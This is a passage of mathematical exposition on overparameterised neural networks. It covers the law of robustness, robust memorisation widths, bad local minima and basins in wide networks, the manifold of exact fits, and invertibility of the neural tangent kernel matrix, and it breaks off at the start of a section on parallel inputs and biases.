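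They scale the inputs to have length about 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input, so it is the part of the squared error that no function of the input can remove. With high probability over the data, every network in the class that fits below this level satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{P}},$$

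where ≳ ignores constants and logarithms. For random labels of 1 and −1 and an exact fit, ε and σ are both 1. A Lipschitz constant that does not grow with N or d then takes about Nd parameters. With N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, that is 153.6 million, roughly the size of a full network with one hidden layer of N units. A network with only 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$.

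The proof first considers a single function f with Lipschitz constant L. It assumes that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, which means that every such function is close to its mean on almost all inputs:

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

The mean of f is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so the probability that f outputs that label on a random input is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, leaving out constants in the exponent. Since about half the training points have that label, the probability that f fits them all is at most about $e^{-Nd/L^2}$.

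A network class contains infinitely many functions, but a finite set can stand in for them. Cover the space of weights with a grid fine enough that every network in the class is within ε/8 of some network on the grid at every input. With P bounded parameters, the grid needs about $e^{P\log(\cdot)}$ points, where the logarithm depends on the range of the weights and on how fast the outputs change with them. The chance that any function on the grid with Lipschitz constant at most L fits the data is then at most

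$$\exp\!\left(P\log(\cdot)-\frac{Nd}{L^2}\right).$$

This is tiny unless P is at least about $Nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

The bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so one can put a smooth bump of height $y_i$ around each point without the bumps overlapping. The sum of the bumps fits the labels, has a bounded Lipschitz constant, and takes N(d+1) parameters to describe. With fewer parameters, one can project the inputs onto P/N dimensions before adding the bumps. The projection brings the points closer together, so the bumps must be steeper, by about the factor in the bound.

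### Where the law applies

The noise assumption is essential, because if all the labels were equal, a constant function would fit them with a Lipschitz constant of zero. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that the conclusion doesn't apply if training stops once the network's error reaches the noise level.

The weights must be bounded too, because with two hidden layers and unlimited weights there are networks that violate the law. With one hidden layer there are none, at least for the ReLU and other continuous piecewise linear activations. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that a ReLU network of width m that fits random labels has

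$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{N}{m\log(mNd)}}.$$

The weights in such a network can be huge, but if the function it computes is smooth, the kinks in that function must be small. Each ReLU unit creates a kink along a hyperplane, and kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope changes by at most 2L across a kink. We can therefore rewrite the network with bounded weights and apply the covering argument. A smooth fit thus takes about one unit per training point, up to a logarithmic factor, and Shmalo shows that 2N ReLU units are enough for well-separated points in high dimensions.

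Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian inputs and for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, weakens this condition to allow heavier, exponential tails. The full bound then holds while P times its logarithmic factor is at most about 61N. For larger P, Peter proves a bound of order $N\sqrt d/P$, which requires only about $N\sqrt d$ parameters for a smooth fit, or 2.8 million in our example instead of 154 million. For data on an arbitrary bounded region, Peter cites a bound of $\sqrt{N/P}$ from *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), which has no factor of d.

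The law is hard to apply to real pictures because they do not fill the space of possible pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a smaller effective dimension, and call the resulting comparison highly speculative. For MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits, they use an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and predict that a smooth fit needs between $10^6$ and $10^7$ parameters. They compare this with experiments in which accuracy under small perturbations jumped from 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.

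For ImageNet they predict $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, assuming an effective dimension in the thousands. That is more than robustly trained networks had in 2021. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would give 560 million parameters for ImageNet's 14 million pictures. Robustly trained networks had already reached that size. The same estimate would lower the figure for CIFAR-10 from 154 million to 2 million.

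A network with Nd parameters is not necessarily smooth. In a 2023 analysis by Bombari and co-authors, as summarised by Peter, models with a frozen random hidden layer stayed sensitive to small perturbations at every size, while models linearised around their starting weights reached the law's bound at about Nd parameters if their activation was an even function. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers, which need about Nd parameters to combine low training error with confident, stable predictions.

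### Fitting a ball around every point

The law of robustness limits how steep a network can be anywhere, whereas robust memorisation constrains the network only near the training points. It requires the network to output $y_i$ on every input within distance μ of $x_i$. The size needed depends on the ratio ρ of μ to half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. This ratio must be less than 1, because otherwise the balls around two points with different labels would touch or overlap.

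A first hidden layer with m units depends on the input only through m weighted sums. If two inputs have the same sums, the network gives them the same output, however deep it is. The first layer must therefore keep balls with different labels apart. Projecting onto a line can shrink the distance between two points by a factor of around $N^2\sqrt d$ but leaves the radius of a ball unchanged, so even small balls can overlap.

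Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, calculate how the width limits ρ when it is smaller than d. In terms of ρ, their theorems state that

$$\rho\le\frac{N^{-2/(m-6)}}{4\sqrt{e\,d}}\ \text{ is always achievable},\qquad \rho>4832\,N^{-2/m}\ \text{ is impossible for some dataset},$$

where e is Euler's number and the first bound requires a width of at least 7. If the width stays fixed, the guaranteed ratio must therefore shrink as a power of N. If d and ρ stay fixed instead, with ρ below about $1/(4\sqrt{ed})$, a width proportional to log N is both necessary and sufficient. With a width of d+6, every ratio below 1 is achievable.

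The exponent 2/m comes from counting the differences between points in opposite classes, of which N points give about $N^2$. Egosi and colleagues arrange the points on two concentric spheres in m+1 dimensions so that these differences point in nearly every direction. Covering all directions to within ρ takes about $(1/\rho)^m$ differences, so $N^2$ are enough when ρ is about $N^{-2/m}$. A layer of m units must map some direction in m+1 dimensions to zero. Some difference lies close to that direction, so the layer makes two balls with different labels overlap.

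For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, a width of 28 is enough for a ratio of about 0.001. The impossibility result is much weaker at this size because of the constant 4832, and excludes only widths 1 and 2. It excludes the 12-unit width of the narrow memorising networks only when N exceeds $10^{22}$.

Larger balls can need much more width. *The Cost of Robustness* proves that for some datasets the first hidden layer needs at least $\rho^2\min(N-1,d)$ units. The proof for $N=d+1$ uses the standard basis vectors $e_1,\dots,e_d$, all with label 1, and the origin with label 2. The smallest distance between the classes is 1, so each ball has radius $\rho/2$.

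Write W for the m-by-d matrix of first-layer weights. Its null space consists of the vectors that W maps to zero. If $Wx=Wx'$ for some x in the ball around $e_j$ and some x′ in the ball around the origin, the network gives both inputs the same label, which is wrong for one of them. The differences x − x′ fill a ball of radius ρ around $e_j$, so this ball must not meet the null space. Every $e_j$ is therefore at least ρ away from the null space. But the squared distances from $e_1,\dots,e_d$ to the null space add up to the rank of W, which is at most m, so at least one of them is no larger than m/d. Hence

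$$\rho^2\le\frac md,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ge\rho^2d.$$

For d = 3,072, a ratio of 0.1 requires at least 31 units and a ratio of 0.5 requires 768.

Up to logarithmic factors, this width is also enough when N is greater than d. A suitable projection onto m dimensions shrinks the distances by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{d/m}$ and leaves the radius of each ball unchanged, so the balls stay apart if $\rho\le\tfrac25\sqrt{m/d}$. When $\rho$ is small, a few dimensions are enough. The network can then divide the projected space into cells, number them and store the label of each occupied cell with the bit-extraction method. The table gives the sizes that *The Cost of Robustness* proves sufficient, ignoring constants, logarithms and the parameters needed to process the input.

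| Ratio ρ | Upper end for N = 50,000, d = 3,072 | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1/(5N\sqrt d)$ | 0.00000007 | Polylogarithmic in N | $\sqrt N$ |
| From there to $1/(5\sqrt d)$ | 0.0036 | Polylogarithmic in N | $N d^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$ |
| From there to 1 | 1 | $\rho^2d$ | $N d^2\rho^4$ |

In the middle row, the network may give wrong outputs on an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball, because a ReLU network cannot jump from one cell number to the next. Very small balls need no more parameters than an exact fit, up to logarithmic factors. For larger balls, the number of parameters known to be sufficient is much larger than the number known to be necessary. At ρ = 0.5, the construction uses about 30 billion parameters for our example, while the width bound requires 2.4 million. The law of robustness does not close this gap, since a network that is correct in every ball can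 still be very steep between them.

### Accuracy on new data

Even a network that is correct near every training point may be wrong elsewhere. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* shows that if two-class data has separated classes and an input distribution with bounded density, some network with about $\sqrt N$ parameters fits every training label but is right on at most 51% of new inputs. The proof modifies the bit-extraction network so that it mislabels as many other points as possible. Other networks of the same size may do well on new data.

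A second theorem in the same paper shows that for every fixed width there are some dimension d larger than that width and some distribution on which every memorising network of that width has at most 51% accuracy, however many training points there are. The abstract summarises this as a requirement that the width be at least d, but narrower networks could still generalise on other distributions.

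The paper also gives a polynomial-time method that does generalise, given enough data. The method covers the training points with convex regions that each contain a single class. It needs up to about $N^2d$ parameters, or 8 trillion for CIFAR-10. In the paper's experiments, the method was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a network trained by stochastic gradient descent.

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the smallest network that fits the data. They study networks of threshold units with binary inputs and weights of 0 or 1. A fixed "teacher" network produces the labels, and each label is then flipped with probability q. If the flips are independent of the inputs, the smallest network of a given depth that fits all the flipped labels has an error of about 2q(1−q) on new noisy data.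 With 10% of the labels flipped, the error is about 18%, compared with 10% for the teacher and 50% for guessing. The network then disagrees with the teacher on about 10% of new inputs.

The reason is that memorising the flips takes few weights. Harel and colleagues show that about $N\,H(q)$ binary weights are enough, where

$$H(q)=-q\log_2q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

For 50,000 points and q = 0.1, that is about 23,500 weights. The teacher's own weights and some smaller terms add to this, but their share shrinks as N grows. There are only about $2^{NH(q)}$ networks of this size. A network with true error E fits N random points with probability $(1-E)^N$, so it is unlikely that any network with E above $1-2^{-H(q)}$ fits them all. This bound is 28% for q = 0.1, and it holds even if the flips depend on the inputs. A more careful argument for independent flips gives the 18%.

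This counting works because each weight holds one bit. The networks with about $\sqrt N$ parameters hold at least N bits in total, which is enough to allow the bad fits described above. Harel and colleagues show that a much larger network, drawn at random from all those that fit the data, usually has a similar error, so good behaviour does not depend on choosing the smallest network. Both results need N to be much larger than $d^2\log d$. With 3,072 binary inputs, that is far more than 9 million training points, so the theorems do not cover a dataset of CIFAR-10's size and dimension.

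## What a layer of width N does to the loss surface

The loss surface is the graph of the training loss as a function of all P parameters. Gradient descent follows the slope of this surface, so it can stall at any critical point, where the gradient is zero. A critical point is a local minimum if no nearby weights have a lower loss, and we call it bad if weights farther away do. A hidden layer of N units guarantees that an exact fit exists, but bad local minima can remain, although many researchers believed otherwise from 1995 to 2019. A layer of this width does rule out a worse kind of trap.

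### Independent features turn a critical point into a fit

For a network with one hidden layer and the loss $\tfrac12\|f-y\|^2$, the gradient with respect to the output weights is $H^\top(f-y)$. This gradient is zero at a critical point, so the error vector $f-y$ is orthogonal to every column of the feature matrix $H$. If $H$ has rank $N$, its columns span the $N$-dimensional space. Only the zero vector is then orthogonal to all of them, so $f=y$ and the network fits the data exactly.

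The same step works when the wide layer lies deeper in the network. Let H now hold the outputs of hidden layer k, and let $\Delta^{(k+1)}$ be the error matrix of the next layer. Its entry in row i and column s is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum entering unit s on training point i. Increasing the weight from unit r to unit s by a small amount changes that sum by $H_{ir}$ times the amount, so the derivative of the loss with respect to this weight is $\sum_i H_{ir}\Delta^{(k+1)}_{is}$. Collecting these derivatives, and those for the biases, gives

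$$[H,\mathbf 1]^\top\Delta^{(k+1)}=0$$

at every critical point, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. If $[H,\mathbf 1]$ has rank N, then $\Delta^{(k+1)}$ must be zero.

It remains to show that the errors at the output are zero too. Backpropagation computes each error matrix from the one above it,

$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\big(\Delta^{(\ell+1)}W^{(\ell)}\big)\circ\sigma',$$

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and σ′ stands for the matrix of activation derivatives. Suppose that σ has a positive derivative everywhere, as the sigmoid, tanh and softplus do. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is zero, then so is $\Delta^{(\ell+1)}W^{(\ell)}$, and if the rows of $W^{(\ell)}$ are independent, $\Delta^{(\ell+1)}$ is zero as well. Repeating this up to the output shows that the critical point is a global minimum. The rows can be independent only if no layer above layer k+1 is wider than the one below it. Widths of 50,000,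 500 and 100 followed by ten outputs satisfy this, but a layer of five units just before the ten outputs does not.

### The theorem of Nguyen and Hein and its narrow scope

Nguyen and Hein build their theorem on this step. They assume the following:

- The inputs are distinct, and σ meets the conditions of their rank result (analytic, strictly increasing, and either bounded or similar to softplus).
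- The loss adds up a twice continuously differentiable function of each error, and this function has zero slope only at its minimum. The squared error qualifies.
- Some hidden layer k has at least N−1 units.
- At the critical point, all weight matrices above layer k+1 have full rank in the sense just described.
- The critical point is non-degenerate with respect to the weights and biases of layer k+1, possibly together with those of some later layers. This means that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is invertible when restricted to these parameters.

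Every such critical point is a global minimum, even if the features are dependent there. Almost all nearby weights in the lower layers give independent features. By the implicit function theorem, the upper weights can be adjusted after a small change in the lower ones to keep the gradient with respect to the upper weights at zero. These nearby points are then global minima, and by continuity the original point has the same loss.

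The last condition fails for every layer of N or more units, so the theorem never applies to such a layer. If layer k has N or more units, $[H,\mathbf 1]$ has more columns than rows, so some nonzero change to the weights and bias of a unit in layer k+1 leaves that unit's input unchanged on every training point. The loss is constant in that direction whatever the other upper weights are, which makes the restricted Hessian singular. With exactly N−1 units, the condition forces $[H,\mathbf 1]$ to be invertible, and the simpler step above already covers that case.

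When a layer has N or more units, every critical point of the training loss is degenerate in the sense relevant to Nguyen and Hein's analysis. They argue that such points should be rare because adding a random linear term to almost any smooth function removes them, but training minimises the loss without that term. Their argument from independent features to a global minimum is still useful, because it holds at any width that allows rank N. It leaves out critical points with dependent features or low-rank weights in the layers above. Weights with dependent features have measure zero, but critical points can too, so a bad local minimum could still have dependent features.

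### A claim that stood for 24 years

In 1995, Xiao-Hu Yu and Guo-An Chen published a theorem that seemed to exclude this possibility. According to the theorem, a network with one hidden layer of at least N sigmoid units has no bad local minima if the inputs all differ in some coordinate. A survey listed it among the main results on training neural networks, and Nguyen and Hein cite a version for N−1 units as proved.

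If H has rank N, moving the output weights in a straight line toward an exact fit lowers the loss to zero. If H has lower rank, an arbitrarily small change to the hidden weights raises the rank to N and makes the same path available, but this does not prove the claim. The path starts at the changed weights, where the loss may be slightly higher than at the original ones, and the loss may fall below its original value only after the weights have moved a long way. The argument therefore does not rule out a local minimum at the original weights, since a local minimum only requires that nearby weights do no better.

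Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, proved that the claim is false. Their construction is easy to check by hand for the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with the labels 0, 3 and 0. Take any number of sigmoid units, give each one an input weight of zero and the same negative bias, and choose equal positive output weights so that the network outputs 1 everywhere. The errors are then 1, −2 and 1, and the loss is 3. If we change the weights and the new outputs are $g(-1)$, $g(0)$ and $g(1)$, the loss changes by

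$$\tfrac12\sum_i\big(g(x_i)-1\big)^2+\big[g(-1)-2g(0)+g(1)\big].$$

The first term cannot be negative. The bracket equals

$$\sum_j v_j\big[\sigma(b_j-w_j)-2\sigma(b_j)+\sigma(b_j+w_j)\big].$$

The sigmoid curves upward for negative arguments, so every term of this sum is at least zero as long as the output weights stay positive and the arguments stay negative. So no small change can lower the loss, even though three or more units could fit the labels exactly. The path from a slightly changed point reaches zero loss, but the loss falls below 3 only after some output weight has become negative.

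### How common bad local minima are

The general construction works at any depth and width, provided the last hidden layer has at least two units. It covers every activation that is smooth near some point and has a nonzero value and nonzero first and second derivatives there. Every continuous function is arbitrarily close to such an activation, which is why the title refers to almost all activations.

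As in the example, the input weights are zero, so each unit's output is the same at every training point and H has rank one. To second order, a small change to the weights changes the network's output by a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. Ding and colleagues choose the labels so that the errors are orthogonal to constants, to each coordinate and to each product of two different coordinates. This leaves the squares of the coordinates, and the signs are such that they can only raise the loss.

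This requires at least as many training points as there are coefficients in a quadratic polynomial in d variables. That number is also the rank limit for quadratic activations. CIFAR-10 has far too few images for the theorem to apply. The labels are also exceptional. If the third label in the example were 0.1 instead of 0, the errors would have a slope, and small input weights would lower the loss.

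Two further theorems remove the restriction to special labels in particular cases. For sigmoid units, one-dimensional inputs and more than five points, bad local minima exist for a set of labels with positive volume, at every width of N or more. The proof starts from a network with one sigmoid unit whose loss has an isolated local minimum. Such a minimum persists under small changes to the data, and splitting the unit into many copies that share its output weight gives a bad minimum of the wide network.

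For the ReLU and other activations with a straight segment, the theorem covers almost all labels once N is greater than d+1 and every hidden layer is wider than the input. We can choose weights that keep every unit on its straight segment at all training points. The network is then linear on the training data, and we can choose the weights so that it computes the best linear fit. Small changes to these weights keep the network linear on the data, so they cannot improve the fit. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units therefore has bad local minima on CIFAR-10, unless the labels are an exact linear function of the pixels.

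With one or two training points, wide networks with suitable activations have no bad local minima. Ding and colleagues first conjectured that this was true for any number of points. They proved it for one point and then for two, and found a counterexample when the proof failed for three.

The introduction to Golikov's *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) still states the refuted claim that all local minima of sufficiently wide nonlinear networks are global, citing a 2019 paper by Nguyen. According to Ding and colleagues, Nguyen's paper proves a weaker result about valleys. Golikov adds that if all local minima were global, gradient descent would converge almost surely, so the mistake also affects conclusions about training.

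### Basins disappear at width N

The bad minimum in the three-point example is part of a plateau, and a path along the plateau leads to lower loss without the loss ever increasing. We can lower one output weight until it is slightly negative, while raising the others so that the network still outputs 1. All input weights are still zero, so the loss stays at 3 throughout. Giving the unit with the negative output weight a small input weight then bends the output downward and brings the loss below 3.

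Li and colleagues prove that the loss surface has no bad basins if the last hidden layer has at least N units. A basin is a closed and bounded set of weights such that every short move from a point in the set to a point outside it raises the loss. It is bad if it contains no global minimum. The theorem holds for any depth, any continuous activation and any loss that is convex in the outputs, provided there is one coordinate in which all the inputs differ. The wide layer may also come earlier if no later layer is wider than the one before it and the later layers' activations are monotonic.

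Changing the weights slightly to make the features independent lets us prove that there are no bad basins, although the same argument fails for local minima. Suppose a bad basin exists, so that every point on a rim around it has a higher loss than its lowest point. Starting from the lowest point, a small enough change to the weights makes the features independent while keeping the loss below the rim. From there, a path along which the loss never rises leads to a global minimum. This minimum lies outside the basin, so the path would have to cross the rim, which is impossible because the loss is higher there than at the start of the path.

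This argument requires that a small change can make the features independent, which is not always possible with the ReLU. Li and colleagues therefore approximate any continuous activation by suitable analytic ones and show that there are still no bad basins in the limit.

Bad basins can exist when the network has N−1 hidden units. For any N distinct numbers as inputs, Li and colleagues construct labels and an activation that give such a network an isolated bad local minimum, which is a basin consisting of a single point. They also give an example with a common activation, the swish $t/(1+e^{-t})$. For the inputs 0.1, 2 and 3, with labels of about −99.9, −1.2 and 6.5, the one-unit network $v\,\sigma(wx)$ has an isolated local minimum at w = v = 1 with a loss of about 5,000, while w = −12.8 and v = 359 give a loss of about 22. These cases were chosen to have bad minima, so many narrower networks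 may have no bad basins.

The distinction matters for training because, as Li and colleagues note, random noise can move the weights along a plateau until they reach an exit, while escaping from a basin requires going uphill. Plain gradient descent lacks this noise. In the three-point example, the loss rises in every direction that leads off the plateau, so gradient descent with small steps ends on the plateau whenever it starts close enough. Convergence proofs for very wide networks avoid this problem by choosing the initial weights at random and showing that the weights then stay in a good region.

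### Restricting training to a good region

With fewer than N units and one output, H cannot have rank N, but the Jacobian can. Any critical point where the Jacobian has rank N is an exact fit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use this in *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* to find a region without bad critical points for networks with one hidden layer of 2N/d units, rounded up to an even number. For CIFAR-10, that is 34 units.

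The construction starts with a mirrored network, in which half of the hidden units have random weights and the other half are copies with the opposite output weights, so the network outputs zero on every input. For suitable smooth activations and inputs drawn from a continuous distribution, the Jacobian with respect to the hidden weights has rank N at this starting point with probability one. The doubling argument of Madden and Thrampoulidis then gives exact fits with hidden weights arbitrarily close to their starting values, although hidden weights closer to the start require larger output weights.

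In a small enough ball around the initial hidden weights, the Jacobian keeps rank N as long as no output weight is zero, so every critical point in this region is an exact fit. But gradient descent may leave the region, and constraining the weights to stay inside it can create new bad minima on the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by changing the training problem. They keep the units in pairs with opposite output weights,

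$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m/2}v_j\big(\sigma(w_j\cdot x)-\sigma(w_{j+m/2}\cdot x)\big),$$

and require the hidden weights to stay within a distance ε of the start. The $v_j$ must stay above a small positive number, and the ratio between any two of them must stay below a fixed limit. All of them can still grow together, which makes up for the short distance that the hidden weights can move. The counterpart of a critical point in a constrained problem is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, where no allowed small move lowers the loss to first order. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss at every KKT point is at most a constant times ε², including at those on the boundary.

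They do not prove that training reaches a KKT point. In their experiments they used projected gradient descent, which moves the weights back into the allowed region after each step. On synthetic data, this method reached a low training error at every width they tried. Ordinary training failed for narrow networks and tended to stop where the Jacobian was nearly singular, as the theory suggests. Adding the distance limit to ordinary training without the mirrored pairs did not help when the network was narrow and ε was small. They also applied the method to the last block of an 18-layer image network. With 64 channels in this block instead of the usual 512, the network's test accuracy was close to that of the full-width network, while ordinary training did worse.

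### The shape of the set of exact fits

The exact fits of an overparameterised network solve N equations $f(x_i)=y_i$ in P unknowns, which suggests that they usually form a set of dimension P−N rather than isolated points. For smooth activations, Sard's theorem shows that, for almost every label vector y, the Jacobian has rank N at every weight setting that fits y. The implicit function theorem then shows that the set of exact fits is either empty or a manifold of dimension P−N, meaning a smooth surface without crossings or corners.

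The smallest example is the network $f(x)=vwx$ with the single training input 1, so P = 2 and N = 1. For the label 1, the fits form the hyperbola vw = 1, which has two separate branches. For the label 0, they form the lines v = 0 and w = 0, which cross at the origin, so the set of fits is not a manifold there. The Jacobian (w, v) is zero only at the origin, so 0 is the only exceptional label. Class labels such as 0 and 1 can be exceptional, but adding a little random noise to them avoids the problem with probability one.

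For CIFAR-10 with one real label per picture, a network with 34 smooth hidden units has 104,516 parameters, and the parameter choices that fit the data exactly form a set of dimension 54,516. With 50,000 hidden units, the set has dimension about 153.65 million in a parameter space of dimension 153.7 million. Even this set has zero volume, so random initial weights almost never fit the data exactly.

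At an exact fit, the Hessian of the squared error is $J^\top J$. If $J$ has rank N, the Hessian has P−N flat directions, which run along the set of fits, and N curved directions, whose curvatures are the eigenvalues of the NTK matrix $K=JJ^\top$. For example, the network with the two ReLU units $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(x-2,0)$ and output weights of 1 fits the labels 1, 4 and 8 at the inputs 1, 3 and 5. It has six parameters and three training points, so there are three flat directions. Two of them only rescale a unit's input weight and bias against its output weight, which leaves the function unchanged. The third changes the function between the training points, so different fits can give different predictions on new data.

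The curvature also limits which fits training can settle on. Near a fit, a gradient step of size η multiplies the deviation along a direction of curvature λ by about 1−ηλ, so the deviation shrinks only if λ is less than 2/η. In the two-unit example the largest eigenvalue of K is about 117, so gradient descent with steps larger than about 0.017 moves away from this fit unless it lands on it exactly. Stochastic gradient descent uses a random part of the data at each step, so the factor changes from step to step. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) uses Lyapunov exponents, the average exponential rates at which small deviations grow or shrink, to describe which fits are stable under stochastic gradient descent.

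## When the neural tangent kernel matrix is invertible

Many convergence proofs rely on the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix $K=JJ^\top$ being well above zero at the random starting weights. This depends on the inputs, the activation and the widths, but not on the labels, because $J$ contains only derivatives of the network's outputs.

### The entries for one hidden layer

Let $z_{ij}=w_j\cdot x_i+b_j$ be the weighted sum that enters unit j on input $x_i$. The derivative of $f(x_i)$ with respect to the output weight $v_j$ is $\sigma(z_{ij})$. With respect to the input weights $w_j$ it is $v_j\sigma'(z_{ij})\,x_i$, and with respect to the bias it is $v_j\sigma'(z_{ij})$. The dot product of rows i and k of J is therefore

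$$K_{ik}=\sum_j\sigma(z_{ij})\,\sigma(z_{kj})+(x_i\cdot x_k+1)\sum_j v_j^2\,\sigma'(z_{ij})\,\sigma'(z_{kj}).$$

For the inputs 3 and 5 in the three-point example from the first section, the first sum is 18. Both ReLU units are active on both inputs, so the second part is (15 + 1) × 2 = 32, and the entry is 18 + 32 = 50.

The first sum is the feature Gram matrix $HH^\top$, whose rank is at most m. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, call the columns of $H$ random features and those behind the second part neural tangent features. In row i, each neural tangent feature is the derivative of one of the m units times one of the d+1 numbers in $(x_i,1)$. There are m(d+1) of these features, so the second part can have rank up to that number. The two parts together can have rank up to m + m(d+1) = m(d+2) = P, so training every layer relaxes the requirement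 for invertibility from m ≥ N to P ≥ N.

Having P ≥ N does not guarantee that K is invertible. For example, a network with 10-dimensional inputs, 10 hidden units, activation $t^2/2$, no biases and output weights fixed at 1 has 100 hidden weights. Its output $\tfrac12\sum_j(w_j\cdot x)^2$ stays the same if we rotate the ten weight vectors into one another. There are 45 independent rotations, which leaves 55 directions that change the function, so K is singular for any 56 training points. The limiting formula in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling* agrees with this count. For a quadratic activation with m units and input dimension d, it gives a fraction of about m/(2d) of the hidden directions that have no effect on the outputs.

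Some training methods use the inverse of K. The Gauss–Newton method normally inverts the P-by-P matrix $J^\top J$, which is singular in every network with more parameters than training points. In *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2019) instead invert the N-by-N matrix K and update the parameters by $-J^\top K^{-1}(f-y)$, which removes all the errors to first order. They apply this to small random batches, so the matrix has only as many rows as the batch has points. If K is invertible for the whole training set, the matrix for every batch is invertible too.

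### The sum over layers

Let $F_k$ be the feature matrix of hidden layer k, with the inputs themselves as $F_0$. Let row i of $B_{k+1}$ hold the derivatives of $f(x_i)$ with respect to the weighted sums entering layer k+1. The derivative with respect to a single weight is a feature from layer k times an entry of $B_{k+1}$. For a network with L hidden layers and no biases, this gives the decomposition that Bombari and colleagues use,

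$$K=\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(F_kF_k^\top\big)\circ\big(B_{k+1}B_{k+1}^\top\big),$$

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and $B_{L+1}$ is a column of ones. The term for k has rank at most $m_km_{k+1}$, the number of weights between the two layers, so the sum can have rank up to P.

No term has a negative eigenvalue, so K is invertible whenever one of the terms is. A layer with N independent features is enough, by an inequality that Schur proved in 1911:

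$$\lambda_{\min}(A\circ B)\ \ge\ \lambda_{\min}(A)\,\min_i B_{ii}.$$

A term can also be invertible when neither of its factors is. Suppose four training points have the features (1,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,1), and the derivatives (1,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Each Gram matrix has rank 2, but their entrywise product is the 4-by-4 identity matrix. Two adjacent layers of about √N units can therefore be enough for invertibility in principle, although proving it for such narrow layers requires analyzing the whole product.

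### Infinitely many random units

Now draw all the weights at random and divide the output by √m. Each entry of K is then an average over m independent units, and as m grows it approaches its expected value,

$$K^\infty_{ik}=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(w\cdot x_i+b)\,\sigma(w\cdot x_k+b)\big]+(x_i\cdot x_k+1)\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(w\cdot x_i+b)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x_k+b)\big],$$

if the output weights have variance 1. The limit depends only on the inputs, the activation and the distribution of the weights. For deeper networks, we can compute it one layer at a time from

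$$K^{(\ell)}=K^{(\ell-1)}\circ\dot G^{(\ell)}+G^{(\ell)},$$

where $G^{(\ell)}$ and $\dot G^{(\ell)}$ are the limiting Gram matrices of layer ℓ's features and of its activation derivatives.

Jacot and colleagues introduced this limit in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They proved that it is invertible for distinct inputs on the unit sphere if the network has at least one hidden layer and the activation is Lipschitz and not a polynomial. Their networks have biases, which make a short proof possible when there is one hidden layer. For any vector u,

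$$u^\top K^\infty u\ \ge\ \mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_i u_i\,\sigma(w\cdot x_i+b)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose σ is continuous and the weights and biases are normally distributed. If $K^\infty u=0$, then the sum on the right is zero for every w and b. Pinkus's theorem then implies that u = 0 if the inputs are distinct and σ is not a polynomial. The inputs do not need to lie on a sphere. The proof uses only the part of $K^\infty$ that comes from the output weights. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) does the same for networks in which a differential equation replaces the stack of layers.

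With one bias-free hidden layer, the inputs must satisfy a stronger condition. According to Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal (2019), in *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets*, Du and co-authors proved that the limit is invertible if the activation is analytic and not a polynomial, and no two inputs are parallel. *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (2023) reviews an argument that also covers the ReLU. It expands σ in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution. If the coefficients are $\mu_r$ and the inputs have length 1, then

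$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma(w\cdot x_i)\,\sigma(w\cdot x_k)\big]=\sum_{r\ge0}\mu_r^2\,(x_i\cdot x_k)^r.$$

For each r, the matrix with entries $(x_i\cdot x_k)^r$ has ones on its diagonal. If no two inputs are parallel, $|x_i\cdot x_k| < 1$ whenever $i \ne k$, so the off-diagonal entries shrink toward zero as r grows. Once their absolute values are all below 1/(N−1), each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which makes the matrix invertible. A non-polynomial activation has nonzero coefficients for arbitrarily large r, so the sum includes at least one of these invertible matrices.

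The same calculation gives a very weak lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. For 50,000 unit vectors with pairwise dot products between −0.9 and 0.9, taking r = 150 shows that the smallest eigenvalue of the ReLU feature part is at least about $5\times10^{-7}$.

### Parallel inputs and biases

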